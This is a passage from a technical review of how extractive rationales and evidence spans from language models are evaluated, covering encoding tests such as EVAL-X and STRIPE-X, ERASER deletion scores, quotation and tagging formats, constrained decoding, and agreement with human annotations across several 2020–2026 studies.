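Hsia and colleagues also evaded detection by EVAL-X. They took the model's prediction for a film review, then selected the words in the review most typical of that label, dividing each word's frequency in training reviews with the label by its frequency in the other reviews. The selection used nothing from the model except its prediction. With ten tokens, EVAL-X got 83.7% of labels right, compared with 92.5% for the model on full reviews. They count a drop of more than 10% as detection, so this selection passed. With 100 tokens, the drop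 almost disappeared.

A second trick works with a single token if the researcher has access to EVAL-X. The researcher picks any word in the review that makes EVAL-X output the model's prediction.

EVAL-X may still be right about the text in the first trick, because words typical of negative reviews often support a negative label. But those words were chosen without any information about how the model reached its prediction, so a high EVAL-X score can't show that the model used them.

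### A stricter test for hidden codes

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, respond by defining what it means for a selection to encode the label. It does so if knowing that the extractor chose certain words gives more information about the label than the words do:

*P*(*Y* | words, and the extractor chose them) ≠ *P*(*Y* | words)

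They tested this on invented reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked Meta's language model Llama 3 to predict the sentiment towards the film and select all the words it had based its prediction on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence, which is needed to tell which adjective describes the film.

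Suppose both endings are equally common, and each adjective is equally likely to be good or bad. For a reader who sees only "hollow" in the second position, there is a 0.5 chance that it describes the film, so the probability of a negative label is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A reader who also knows that the extractor always picks the adjective describing the film can be certain that the label is negative. The selection therefore encodes information from the sentence it leaves out.

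EVAL-X scores a selection by the average log probability of the correct label given the selected words. The encoding selection scores log 0.75 = −0.29. An extractor that selects the second adjective whatever the ending doesn't encode, but it scores only −0.56. Selecting the right adjective together with the ending would score 0, the best possible. Puli and colleagues prove that, in general, a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but that if a length limit rules out such a selection, one that encodes can score higher than one that doesn't.

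The STRIPE-X score subtracts a penalty for any information that the choice of words conveys beyond the words themselves. With a large enough penalty, every encoding selection ranks below every non-encoding one. In practice, another model has to estimate the probabilities used to compute the penalty, and errors in its estimates can reverse the ranking.

### Using the scores on large language models

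Researchers still use the ERASER scores, including on large language models. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) uses them to test a new gradient method called GIM on seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. GIM addresses a form of redundancy inside the model. If two tokens carry the same information and each gets half the attention, reducing the attention score of one shifts attention to the other. The output stays the same, so the gradients make neither score look important. GIM calculates gradients as if attention were spread more evenly, which better approximates the effect of changing both scores together. It also makes two other corrections.

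Edin and colleagues replace tokens with a blank space, one after another, until none are left. For comprehensiveness they start with the most important token, and for sufficiency with the least important. Each score is the average fall in the model's output as a share of its output on the full text. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2:

| Method | BoolQ: comprehensiveness | BoolQ: sufficiency | FEVER: comprehensiveness | FEVER: sufficiency |
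|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient times input | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| AttnLRP | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GIM | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

GIM is slightly better than AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation, and much better than the older methods. The comparison has no random ranking, so it isn't clear how good a score of 0.72 is. But the formulas imply that a random ranking should get the same average for both scores, because a random order is still random when reversed. On FEVER, the three older methods have lower comprehensiveness than sufficiency, so deleting tokens from the highest-ranked down did less damage than deleting them from the lowest-ranked up. Each of these methods is therefore probably worse than a random ranking on at least one of the two scores.

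Researchers should routinely compare each rationale with several random selections of the same length, preferably divided into similar spans, because scattered deletions disrupt a text more than removing one sentence does. If deleting the rationale lowers the probability by 0.40 and deleting random text lowers it by 0.35, only the difference of 0.05 is evidence for the rationale. ERASER's first results included a random control, and on FEVER, attention's sufficiency score was no better than the random ranking's.

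The scores should be reported with the model's output on blank input, as Carton and colleagues' harmless comment shows. They are also hard to compare between models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the highest and lowest averaged deletion scores that any ranking can get depend partly on the model's internal workings. A score of 0.6 may be close to the maximum for one model and mediocre for another. The paper proposes rescaling the scores using each model's limits, but finding those limits takes a lot of computation. Comparing several methods on the same model avoids this problem. Repeating the test with a second way of removing text would show whether the result depends on how the text was removed.

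Large language models also add noise to these scores. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that these models can give different outputs for identical input, and that removing a comma can change the answer. A researcher should therefore run the unchanged text several times and try trivial edits, to see how much the output varies when no evidence has been removed.

Even with these controls, the scores measure only how the output responds to changes in the text. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asks language models to name the three factors that mattered most to a decision, then tests each factor by changing the input. The models' rankings agreed only partly with the measured effects, and the three named factors were often not the three strongest. The paper rightly presents this as a finding about observable behaviour and does not claim to have recovered the models' internal reasoning.

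## How a language model is made to point at exact spans

Each extractor described so far learned one task. A model trained to find support for "positive" or "negative" in film reviews can't find the clause in a contract that sets the notice period. To do that, a developer needs new labelled examples and another round of training. A user can ask a large language model for the supporting text in ordinary words, whatever the document and the question.

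BERT and similar models produce an output for every input token, so each label corresponds to a known position in the text. A large language model instead writes new text, one token at a time. If it writes "the plot makes no sense" as evidence from a film review, the output doesn't show where those words occur in the review. The model may have copied them exactly, altered them slightly or made them up. Other software has to check whether they are a verbatim span, which occurs word for word in the source, and find its position.

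### Early generated rationales

In *WT5?!* (2020), Narang, Roberts and colleagues trained T5, a Google model that turns one text into another, to write a label followed by an explanation. For example, given "explain sentiment:" followed by a review that called the acting terrible, the model learned to write "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without the word "explain", it wrote only the label. On datasets with marked rationales, the model wrote out the supporting spans one after another. A program then looked for each span in the input and ignored any it couldn't find, which Narang and colleagues say "rarely happened".

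The largest version reached a token F1 of 76.9 on MultiRC, where the best earlier score was 45.6. But it needed many marked examples, and with fewer than 10,000 it scored 0 on MultiRC. The team also warned that the model could make up a plausible explanation unrelated to how it reached its prediction.

Invented spans were common on some datasets. In *FiD-Ex*, Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues (2021) found that the share of WT5's explanation sentences that matched no input sentence exactly was 3.9% on MultiRC, 8% on BoolQ, 21% on FEVER, 60% on film reviews and 69% on trial reports. This count includes trivial copying slips, but some of the sentences were plainly fabricated. In a review of a film about a man called Truman, one sentence begins "for the first time in his life" and describes his growing suspicion that things are not what they seem. WT5 began with the same words but continued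 "truman shows some of the oddest, most upbeat and affectionate attitudes".

FiD-Ex avoids this by numbering every sentence and training the model to write the numbers. Asked whether Sanskrit is the first language of the world, the model writes "False explanation: S2 explanation: S3", and a program looks up those two sentences. With the same input length, this raised token F1 on all five datasets, from 70.7 to 83.4 on FEVER and from 29.3 to 57.5 on film reviews. On MultiRC, 2,000 marked examples were enough for a score of 69.8.

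A model that cites evidence by sentence number can't misquote the text, but it can cite sentences that don't exist. Asked whether Costa Rica is part of the Ring of Fire, the model returned sentences 261 to 270, none of which were in its input. The marked evidence was sentences 121 to 128. Lakhotia and colleagues found this kind of error in 2 of the 50 imperfect answers they examined. They did not report ERASER's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, because they wanted to give users evidence for a prediction, not to show what had caused it.

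### Ways of returning a span

Current language models can follow a description of the format without special training. Suppose a review contains "The plot is dull and the acting is definately dull", and a user asks which words criticise the acting. The right span is "definately dull", misspelling included.

| Format | What the model reads | Correct output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, then a search | The sentence | definately dull | "definitely dull", which is not in the source, or "dull", which is in it twice |
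| Full copy with tags | The sentence | The plot is dull and the acting is @@definately dull## | The copy corrects the spelling and no longer matches the source |
| Character positions | The sentence | 35 to 50 | 30 to 45, which selects "g is definately" |
| Word numbers | 1 The 2 plot 3 is … 9 definately 10 dull | 9 to 10 | The wrong numbers, because the added digits make the text harder to read |
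| Sentence numbers | S1 The plot is dull and … | S1 | A number that does not exist; even the right one includes the remark about the plot |
| Restricted quotation | The sentence | definately dull | "The plot is dull", which is verbatim but about the wrong thing |

(The character positions count from 0 and leave out the character at the end position.)

*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) traces these errors to two weaknesses. Language models tend to "fix" spelling, capitalization and even factual mistakes when they copy text. They are also bad at counting characters, because they read tokens and learn only indirectly how many characters each one contains. A program can work around the first weakness by searching for approximate matches, but it may then pick the wrong passage. If a word is repeated, the model can be asked to specify which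 occurrence it means, such as the second "dull", but this again relies on counting.

### How the formats compare

Semin and colleagues tested the formats on four tasks: finding names in 13 languages, grammatical errors in learners' essays, errors in machine translations, and patterns in sequences of about 100 random words. One pattern was any word followed by "dry", unless "house" came before it. This last task tested how well the formats work when the same words keep recurring. None of the tasks required the models to find support for an answer, so the results measure how well models locate text more than how well they choose rationales.

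The scores are F1 over characters, in percent, and a character counts only if its span also has the right category. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with its reasoning switched off:

| Format | Names | Grammar | Translation errors | Repeated patterns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full copy with tags | 73.3 | 27.2 | 10.2 | 40.2 |
| Character positions | 19.1 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 34.1 |
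| Character positions, printed in the text | 33.7 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 45.4 |
| Quotation | 74.1 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 42.8 |
| Quotation with occurrence number | 73.0 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 70.1 |
| Restricted quotation | 73.3 | 17.4 | 11.2 | 40.1 |

Unaided character positions perform worst on every task. Printing the positions in the text helps, but some models benefit far more than others. On names, it raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 27.7 to 70.0. The occurrence number makes a large difference only when the same text appears more than once.

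Tags gave every model its best score on grammar. Quotation is awkward there because a missing word leaves nothing to quote, so the team had the models quote the word before the gap. Tags also did well on other tasks. Using them, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 88.9 on names, 52.9 on grammar and 93.3 on repeated patterns, but only 14.2 on translation errors, where the hard part is recognising the error.

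Letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering raised its score from 40.2 to 89.4 when it marked repeated patterns with tags, and from 19.1 to 69.8 when it identified names by character position. The model sometimes worked through the text character by character to find a position. On long inputs, this could use up the 16,384-token limit before the model gave an answer.

Tags make the output much longer. For a text of *n* characters with *m* spans of average length *l*, the team's output formats need roughly

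tags: *n* + 28*m*

quotations: 13 + *m*(29 + *l*)

positions: 17*m*

characters. A typical essay in the grammar data has 867 characters and 14 marked errors averaging about 4 characters, which works out at about 1,260 characters for tags, 480 for quotations and 240 for positions. For a long contract with one relevant clause, the difference would be enormous.

### Listing spans or highlighting them in the text

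In *SEER*, Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) got a less favourable result for tags. They asked open models to find the words that express a speaker's emotion in transcribed speech, using 200 single sentences and 200 five-sentence passages. In one version of the task, the model listed the spans, and in the other it reproduced the whole text with asterisks around the spans. They tested 14 models on the first version but only the larger ones on the second, because the smaller ones did badly on simple practice examples.

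The table shows F1 scores from 0 to 1, with a basic prompt.

| Model | One sentence: list | One sentence: highlight | Five sentences: list | Five sentences: highlight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.673 | 0.553 | 0.405 | 0.322 |
| Phi 4 14B | 0.542 | 0.428 | 0.342 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.614 | 0.413 | 0.391 | 0.284 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.429 | 0.253 | 0.280 | 0.150 |

Sampath and colleagues attribute the drop to copying errors, since a highlighted answer scores 0 if it changes the text at all, even if the right words are between the asterisks. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Llama 3.3 also chose different spans when it highlighted. Where the marked evidence contained an obvious emotional word, it often highlighted only that word, such as "disgust" instead of "I would like to state my utter disgust". It did this in 26.6% of such single sentences when highlighting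 and 6.9% when listing. However, models can invent spans when listing. Of the spans the smallest Phi model listed for single sentences, 16.3% were not in the text, even ignoring capitals and punctuation.

The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams treat imperfect copies differently. When a copy doesn't match the source, Semin and colleagues' program estimates where each tagged span should be, searches for its words, and takes the nearest occurrence, so a corrected typo elsewhere in the essay does no harm. Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, ran Gemma 4 31B on the same essays but discarded every answer whose copy was altered. They scored 36.3 with ordinary tags, compared with 52.9 for Semin and colleagues. The prompts also differed, but anyone who uses tags without another safeguard should include a recovery step.

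### Allowing only text from the source

The safeguard is to make copying errors impossible. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software picks the next token according to those scores. Constrained decoding rules out some tokens before the choice. Semin and colleagues' LogitMatch, the restricted quotation in the tables above, works like this:

1. The model writes freely until it opens a quotation.
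2. The first token of the quotation must occur in the source.
3. Every later token must continue the source from that point, or the model must close the quotation.

If the model starts a quotation with "defin", the only possible continuation in the example is "ately", so it can't correct the spelling. It can still quote "dull" by itself, and the software still can't determine which occurrence of the word the quotation refers to.

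LogitMatch improved Qwen3-8B's grammar score from 12.1 to 17.4. In the names data, which has spaces around hyphens, it also stopped Llama from changing "Saint - Gaudens" to "Saint-Gaudens". But a quotation that the program can find may still be the wrong one, and on names overall, LogitMatch raised the score only for Gemma 4 and slightly lowered it for the other three open models.

Štulc and Drchal applied the same idea to tags. Semin and colleagues had tried this but abandoned it because of trouble with tokens that contain both text and part of a tag. The software keeps a cursor in the source. At each step, the model can only copy the text that comes next, open a tag with an allowed label, or close one. It can't stop until it has copied everything. The cursor gives the position of every span, so the two occurrences of "dull" are never confused. The software compares bytes, the units in which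 computers store text, instead of whole tokens, so a span can also begin or end inside a word, as 22% of the marked translation errors do. For a reasoning model, the constraint applies only to the answer, not to the reasoning before it.

Štulc and Drchal tested six models on six datasets. Of 255,312 constrained answers, 56 (0.022%) failed to reproduce the source, each time because the model ran out of tokens or never finished its reasoning. With the same prompts and no constraint, 34.6% of answers altered the text. They also tested a form of quotation in which the model copies a few surrounding words along with the span, so that a program can find the right occurrence. The program could not find 8.5% of these spans, or 22.4% on questions about legal passages.

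Constrained tags were still less accurate than quotation on four of the six datasets. These are average F1 scores, in percent, for three models with two reasoning settings each:

| Task | Constrained tags | Ordinary tags | Quotation with context |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Names in news reports | 70.4 | 57.1 | 77.1 |
| Names in 12 languages | 66.5 | 62.7 | 84.0 |
| Toxic comments | 16.9 | 24.2 | 27.9 |
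| Answers in legal passages | 34.4 | 32.3 | 33.4 |
| Translation errors | 9.6 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| Grammar | 24.7 | 21.5 | 37.6 |

Štulc and Drchal explain that a model copying a whole text must decide at every candidate whether to open a tag, and it opens too many. In the legal passages, the task closest to rationale extraction, the constrained spans averaged 138 characters, compared with 63 for the human answers and 35 for the quotations. But constrained tagging completely missed 31.5% of the human answers, while quotation missed 39.1%. Accepting longer spans for fewer misses could be a good tradeoff if a person will review the suggestions.

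Results for legal passages also vary widely between models, which the average does not show. With reasoning off, Qwen3.8 27B scored 41.8 with constrained tags and 17.4 with quotation, while the much smaller Gemma 4 E2B scored 11.2 with tags and 38.6 with quotation. Choosing a format without testing it on the intended model would be unwise.

Constrained tagging uses about 3.6 times as many output tokens as quotation on the legal passages when reasoning is off. It also requires access to the model's token scores, so it can't work through a commercial interface that returns only text. With such an interface, the practical option is to ask for a quotation and check it afterwards.

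### What an exact match guarantees

An exact-match check shows that a quotation's words are in the source, but not that they support the answer. For example, "The lighting is lovely" appears verbatim in the film review from the first section, so it would pass as the quotation for the label "negative". So would "the plot makes no sense", taken from a review that says "Nobody could claim the plot makes no sense". Even a quotation that supports the answer may have played no part in producing it.

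In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) measured how often verbatim quotations fail and whether asking for them changes the answers. They gave three commercial models the titles and abstracts of 200 cancer trials. The models had to say whether each trial admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease (cancer that has spread), both or neither, and could answer "unclear". They returned only a label in one condition and added a quotation in the other. The quotation had to match a continuous stretch of the abstract exactly, apart from spacing. The team ran each condition three times.

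In the table, arrows show the change when the team required a quotation. Accuracy is based on the majority answer from the three runs. Agreement between runs is measured with a version of kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Usable answers (%) | Accuracy (%) | Agreement between runs | Runs with an exact quotation (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 → 84.3 | 78.5 → 77.5 | 0.969 → 0.967 | 83.3 |
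| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3 → 92.8 | 93.0 → 91.0 | 0.891 → 0.829 | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 → 94.5 | 78.5 → 72.5 | 0.905 → 0.928 | 91.2 |

All three models answered "unclear" somewhat more often when they had to quote. Accuracy fell slightly for each, but only Claude's drop was statistically significant. Between runs, the labels stayed fairly stable, but Gemini's quotations for the same trial varied a good deal. Their average word overlap was 0.66, compared with about 0.90 for the other two models.

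Between 96% and 99% of the quotations the models returned were exact, and in most runs without an exact quotation, the model had declined to answer. But the team also had a language model judge whether each quotation supported its label, showing it only those two pieces of text. The judge rated the label as supported in only 48.0% to 78.8% of cases, depending on which models wrote and judged the answers. Gemini had the highest accuracy but the lowest rate of support, at 48.0% to 59.0%, so many of its correct labels must have come with quotations that the judge rated inadequate.

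The task may have caused some of these failures. When a trial admits both groups, its abstract may mention them in different sentences, but the rule allowed only one continuous quotation. The human labelers also used the full article where the abstract was unclear, so the abstract may not always have contained enough evidence. Windisch and colleagues did not check the judges against experts.

Still, the judges' verdicts were more useful than the exact-match check for filtering answers. Keeping only Claude's answers with exact quotations barely changed its F1, from 0.777 to 0.774. Keeping only those with quotations that a judge considered supportive raised it to between 0.856 and 0.917, but left at least a quarter of the answers for a person to check.

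## How well spans located by language models match human markings

Researchers usually check whether a model picked the right spans by comparing them with spans that people marked, using overlap scores like ERASER's. These scores measure plausibility, and they depend heavily on whether the annotators marked the shortest convincing phrase or every supporting passage.

### The shortest convincing phrase

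Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, collected Czech and Slovak claims from readers' comments on online news and paired each with a relevant document. For each of 186 pairs, two people from a pool of eight non-experts separately highlighted the "minimal portion" that supported the claim. The researchers likewise prompted models for the smallest parts of the text that directly support the claim.

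Two people can follow these instructions and still mark different numbers of spans, since neither has to find every justification. Jarolím and colleagues therefore score the spans in pairs. They remove common function words, calculate the token F1 of every possible pair, and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total F1, much as AVeriTeC's score does. A document's score is the average F1 of its pairs.

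Suppose one annotator marks both complaints in our film review, "The plot makes no sense" and "I wanted to leave after an hour", and another marks only the complaint about the plot. They share 5 of the 12 marked words, so ordinary token F1, counting every word, would be 0.59. With pairing, the two identical spans match, the leftover span doesn't count, and the score is 1. Pairing is fair to annotators who stopped early, but a model that finds only one of three justifications can also get full marks, so the scores are a poor measure of completeness.

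Even with this allowance, the two annotators' average F1 was only 48 out of 100. Qwen3 14B scored 56 and the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 55 against one of the two sets of human markings. These models agreed with that set better than the other annotators did, but each model's score covers only the documents for which it gave a valid answer. Those documents may be the easier ones, which would inflate the models' scores.

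Every model's spans also matched the markings people made in Label Studio, a common annotation program, more closely than they matched those made in the team's own tool. The cause is unclear, but the choice of software may affect how much people highlight.

Many answers were invalid, often because the models had not copied the text exactly. Larger models generally did better. Qwen2.5 72B had the fewest invalid answers, while Gemma 3 4B failed on more than half of the documents. But Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b were unreliable for their size, and Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 685 billion parameters. The worst model, Mixtral 8x7B, failed on 61.8% of documents. Jarolím and colleagues count it among the smallest, but it has about 47 billion parameters in total, so it is another exception. Among valid answers, agreement with people stopped improving beyond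 medium-sized models. Restricting the models' output to text from the source would have prevented the copying errors, but the team didn't do this.

### The most relevant passages

In *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked the text "most relevant" to a query, an instruction that required neither minimal nor complete evidence. The paper's system searches the ACL Anthology, a library of over 120,000 papers on computational linguistics, and answers only with quotations. A language model created test queries by writing questions about randomly chosen passages and shortening the questions into the fragments people type into search boxes. The system retrieved five passages for each of 20 queries. Members of the team judged 47 of these 100 passages relevant and marked 78 spans in them.

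The amount they marked varied widely. For a query about when a parser should treat two sequences as equivalent, they marked one 92-character sentence in a 4,700-character passage and 1,447 of the 1,902 characters in another.

The table shows word-level scores in percent. They cover all 100 passages, so anything a model extracts from the 53 irrelevant ones lowers its precision.

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
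|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Mistral Small | 40.4 | 56.0 | 46.9 |
| Mistral Small, paragraph prompt | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 44.7 | 40.9 | 42.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, paragraph prompt | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 |
| Zilliz Semantic Highlight | 47.0 | 22.1 | 30.1 |
| Provence | 27.6 | 45.7 | 34.4 |
| Small extractor | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |

The paragraph prompt encourages a model to select more text. It raised recall and lowered precision, which left Mistral's F1 almost unchanged but helped Qwen, whose default selections were too short. Zilliz and Provence are earlier highlighting models, designed to cut irrelevant text from search results before a language model reads them.

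The small extractor has 150 million parameters. It reads the query and the passage together and classifies each token as evidence or not. It learned from about 21,000 query-passage pairs that Qwen labelled using the paragraph prompt, yet its F1 is seven points higher than Qwen's.

The small extractor does best mainly because it marks nothing when a passage contains no evidence. It started from a model already trained to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query, and about half of its training examples contained no evidence. It left 60 of the 100 passages unmarked, compared with 35 for Mistral with the paragraph prompt. For example, one query was for the number of downsampled training examples in hate speech detection. One retrieved passage described a hate speech dataset in detail but never mentioned downsampling. The small extractor correctly marked nothing, while four other extractors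 marked tables of dataset sizes or text about merging labels.

The small extractor is a better filter than Mistral with the paragraph prompt, but it finds less of the evidence. It covered at least 80% of the text of only 29 of the 78 human spans, compared with 51 for Mistral. Mistral is the better choice for a researcher who wants to miss as little evidence as possible, despite the extra reading.

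Twenty queries are enough to show large differences. The paragraph prompt raised recall by 12 to 17 points for all three models that Recski and colleagues tried it on, and the small extractor's precision was about 20 points higher than that of any large model. But the extractor's five-point lead in F1 over GLM-5 could easily depend on a few queries, especially since the five passages for each query are related and some marked spans are very long. The team also tried four cut-offs for the extractor on these same 100 passages and reported the best result, which probably overstates its performance slightly.

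The study did not measure agreement between annotators, so it isn't clear how close an F1 of 53.6 is to human performance. Its 20 invented queries also can't represent everything researchers search for. The small extractor's advantage over the earlier highlighters is better established, because a version trained on several subjects also beat Zilliz and Provence on three other datasets.

### All the evidence

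Hospitals assign each patient's diagnoses standard codes, such as I10 for high blood pressure, and use them for billing and audits. For *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026), an annotator with a medical degree read 150 discharge summaries and highlighted all the text that supported each code. This produced 5,391 spans, about 36 per summary. An earlier dataset typically had one span per code.

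The table shows F1 in percent for exact matches, counted by whole span and by token.

| Source of the rationale | Span F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 21.6 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.6 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.5 | 20.6 |
| Medical terms already linked to codes | 10.3 | 6.3 |
| Attention in PLM-ICD, a coding model | 0.5 | 4.3 |

The language models' rationales were by far the most plausible, but their task was easier because Gemini received a code and only had to find text related to it, whereas the attention weights came from a model that had to assign the codes itself. Gemini's spans may be good evidence for a diagnosis, but they can't show why PLM-ICD assigned the code.

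To measure human agreement, a second medically trained annotator marked evidence for some of the codes in 13 summaries. The F1 between the two annotators was 53.3 by token and 31.6 by span. The second annotator marked 80% of the tokens that the main annotator had marked, but the main annotator had marked only 44% of the tokens that the second did. Even when told to mark everything, the main annotator left out much of the text that the second considered support.

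Gemini matched the human markings much better when its prompt included examples from five annotated summaries. Its token F1 rose from 27.0 to 53.8 for high blood pressure and from 28.0 to 47.9 for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), although the atrial fibrillation test had only 11 summaries. Examples can teach a model what kinds of evidence to look for, but they also teach it the annotator's habits. For long-term use of anticoagulants, the examples included aspirin, which is an antiplatelet drug, not an anticoagulant. A model that copies that choice may score higher even though its evidence is worse.

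Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, also tested models against exhaustive markings, using 120 search queries and over 10,000 relevant Wikipedia articles in which human assessors had marked "all, and only, relevant text". The models had particular trouble when only a small part of a long article was relevant, or when the relevant text was in several separate places. Readers would most want help with some of these articles. About a third of all the articles tested had more than one marked passage.

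### Training on a larger model's markings

Li and colleagues also trained a small model on Gemini's markings of 5,000 discharge summaries. On summaries with the 50 most common codes, it matched whole human spans better than Gemini did (an F1 of 26.5 compared with 18.2) but matched individual tokens less well (21.8 compared with 29.4). They explain that Gemini sometimes misses a phrase that it marks elsewhere, while the small model learns from many summaries to mark the phrase every time. However, the small model was worse than PLM-ICD at assigning the codes, with an F1 averaged over codes of 53.5 compared with 61.1.

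A language model can produce useful training data even if it is not very good at the underlying task. In *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, Popovič and Färber (2025) gave a model a text, a statement and the correct label for whether the text supports or contradicts the statement, so the model only had to mark the text that justified the label. Its selections had an intersection over union of 69% with manual ones. Popovič and Färber chose the model and prompt from 15 models and 20 prompts using manually marked data, so this figure may be somewhat optimistic.

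A classifier trained to mark these spans and predict from them got 65.8% of labels right on the main test. It got only 33.0% right on HANS, which is designed to expose models that rely on superficial patterns in wording, so good markings in the training data don't guarantee sound reasoning.

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, reverse the usual order. Instead of asking a model to find evidence for an existing answer, their method, SynQA, works as follows:

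1. Choose some sentences from Wikipedia, sometimes following links from one article to another.
2. Have Llama 70B write a question and an answer that those sentences fully support.
3. Add up to three similar articles as distractions.
4. Train a small model to find the original sentences.

The evidence is known in advance because the question was written from it. Other sentences could still support the same answer by chance, though the team expects this to be rare.

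The method was tested on two datasets with marked sentences, SQuAD, where questions usually need one sentence, and HotpotQA, where they need several. In the table, P is precision and R is recall, both in percent. Llama 1B is a model with one billion parameters.

| Model | Extra training data | SQuAD: P | SQuAD: R | HotpotQA: P | HotpotQA: R |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 70B | None | 95.3 | 95.6 | 87.6 | 37.5 |
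| Llama 1B | None | 37.5 | 62.0 | 5.3 | 28.1 |
| Llama 1B | Evidence found by other models | 89.8 | 96.5 | 50.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 1B | SynQA | 96.0 | 96.2 | 89.6 | 69.4 |
| Llama 1B | SQuAD | 98.4 | 98.4 | 48.7 | 20.0 |
| Llama 1B | HotpotQA | 41.3 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 79.9 |

On HotpotQA, SynQA's main advantage over the much larger Llama 70B is recall. Llama 70B rarely selected a wrong sentence but found little more than a third of those the annotators marked. It may have selected the sentence that states the answer and left out the steps leading to it, which the annotators also marked.

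The last two rows suggest that much of what a model learns from such data is how much to select. Llama 1B found only a fifth of the marked sentences in HotpotQA when trained on SQuAD, and selected mostly unmarked sentences in SQuAD when trained on HotpotQA. Each version did well on the dataset it was trained on, so neither was simply bad at recognising evidence.

SynQA doesn't always beat larger models. On CoQA, which includes children's stories and school exams, its F1 was 74.8, compared with 79.8 for Llama 70B. SynQA's training data came entirely from Wikipedia.

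### Citations inside a written answer

A model that writes a free-form answer has to select both its claims and the text that supports them. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) asked two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, to follow each claim with a document number and a verbatim quotation. The instructions were to give evidence for each claim, but a model's document score is higher if it cites every document that the dataset lists as relevant.

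They tested biomedical questions from BioASQ, ambiguous factual questions from ASQA, and questions in 32 fields from ExpertQA. In one version, the models simply followed the prompt. In another, a program replaced inexact quotations with the most similar passage in the cited document, and the model could try again up to three times if its citations were invalid. These are Qwen3-8B's F1 scores, in percent:

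| Dataset | Documents, prompt only | Documents, with correction | Quotations, prompt only | Quotations, with correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ASQA | 33.9 | 81.0 | 12.8 | 61.9 |
| BioASQ | 58.1 | 49.3 | 6.2 | 24.2 |
| ExpertQA | 56.4 | 53.9 | 5.6 | 28.4 |

Qwen found the right document much more often than the right quotation. Correction greatly improved the quotations, so many of the original failures came from invalid or inexact citations rather than a poor choice of evidence. But correction lowered Gemma's quotation score on BioASQ from 28.8 to 20.9.

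The scores also depend on where the reference quotations came from. ASQA and ExpertQA identified only the relevant documents, so the team had GPT-5.4-mini extract the supporting text and then reviewed it by hand. On BioASQ, which already had marked evidence, this method matched that evidence with a token F1 of about 85%. That is good agreement, but the scores on ASQA and ExpertQA still partly measure how well one language model matches another.

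Models often left out relevant documents. Each BioASQ question came with five, but 81.8% of citations were to the first two. Yeginbergen and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency of language models to neglect information in the middle of a long input. Models could also stop citing once they have enough evidence, if several documents support the same claim. A test could put the only supporting document fourth, so that citing only the first two would clearly be a mistake.

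### Wrong text or a different amount of text

A low overlap score can mean that the model chose irrelevant text, missed something essential, or chose good evidence that the annotator didn't mark. To tell these apart, someone has to read the spans that don't match. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, did this for models that marked problems in a text instead of evidence for an answer. The models looked for errors in 2,854 translations and 1,200 reports generated from data, and for propaganda techniques in 100 news articles. The guidelines defined categories of problem, and annotators had to mark each instance, so the reference markings were meant to be complete.

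The best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other on the generated reports, but did much worse on propaganda. Gamma measures agreement on the position and category of each span, corrected for chance, and a perfect match scores 1. The best model scored 0.16 on propaganda, while expert annotators had scored 0.31 with each other.

Kasner and colleagues then judged 216 of the models' annotations without knowing which model had made each one, and considered 49.5% correct. These correct annotations had only 24% character overlap with human annotations of the same category, or 51% if the category didn't have to match. Much of the apparent error therefore came from correct annotations that the human annotators had not made or had put in a different category.

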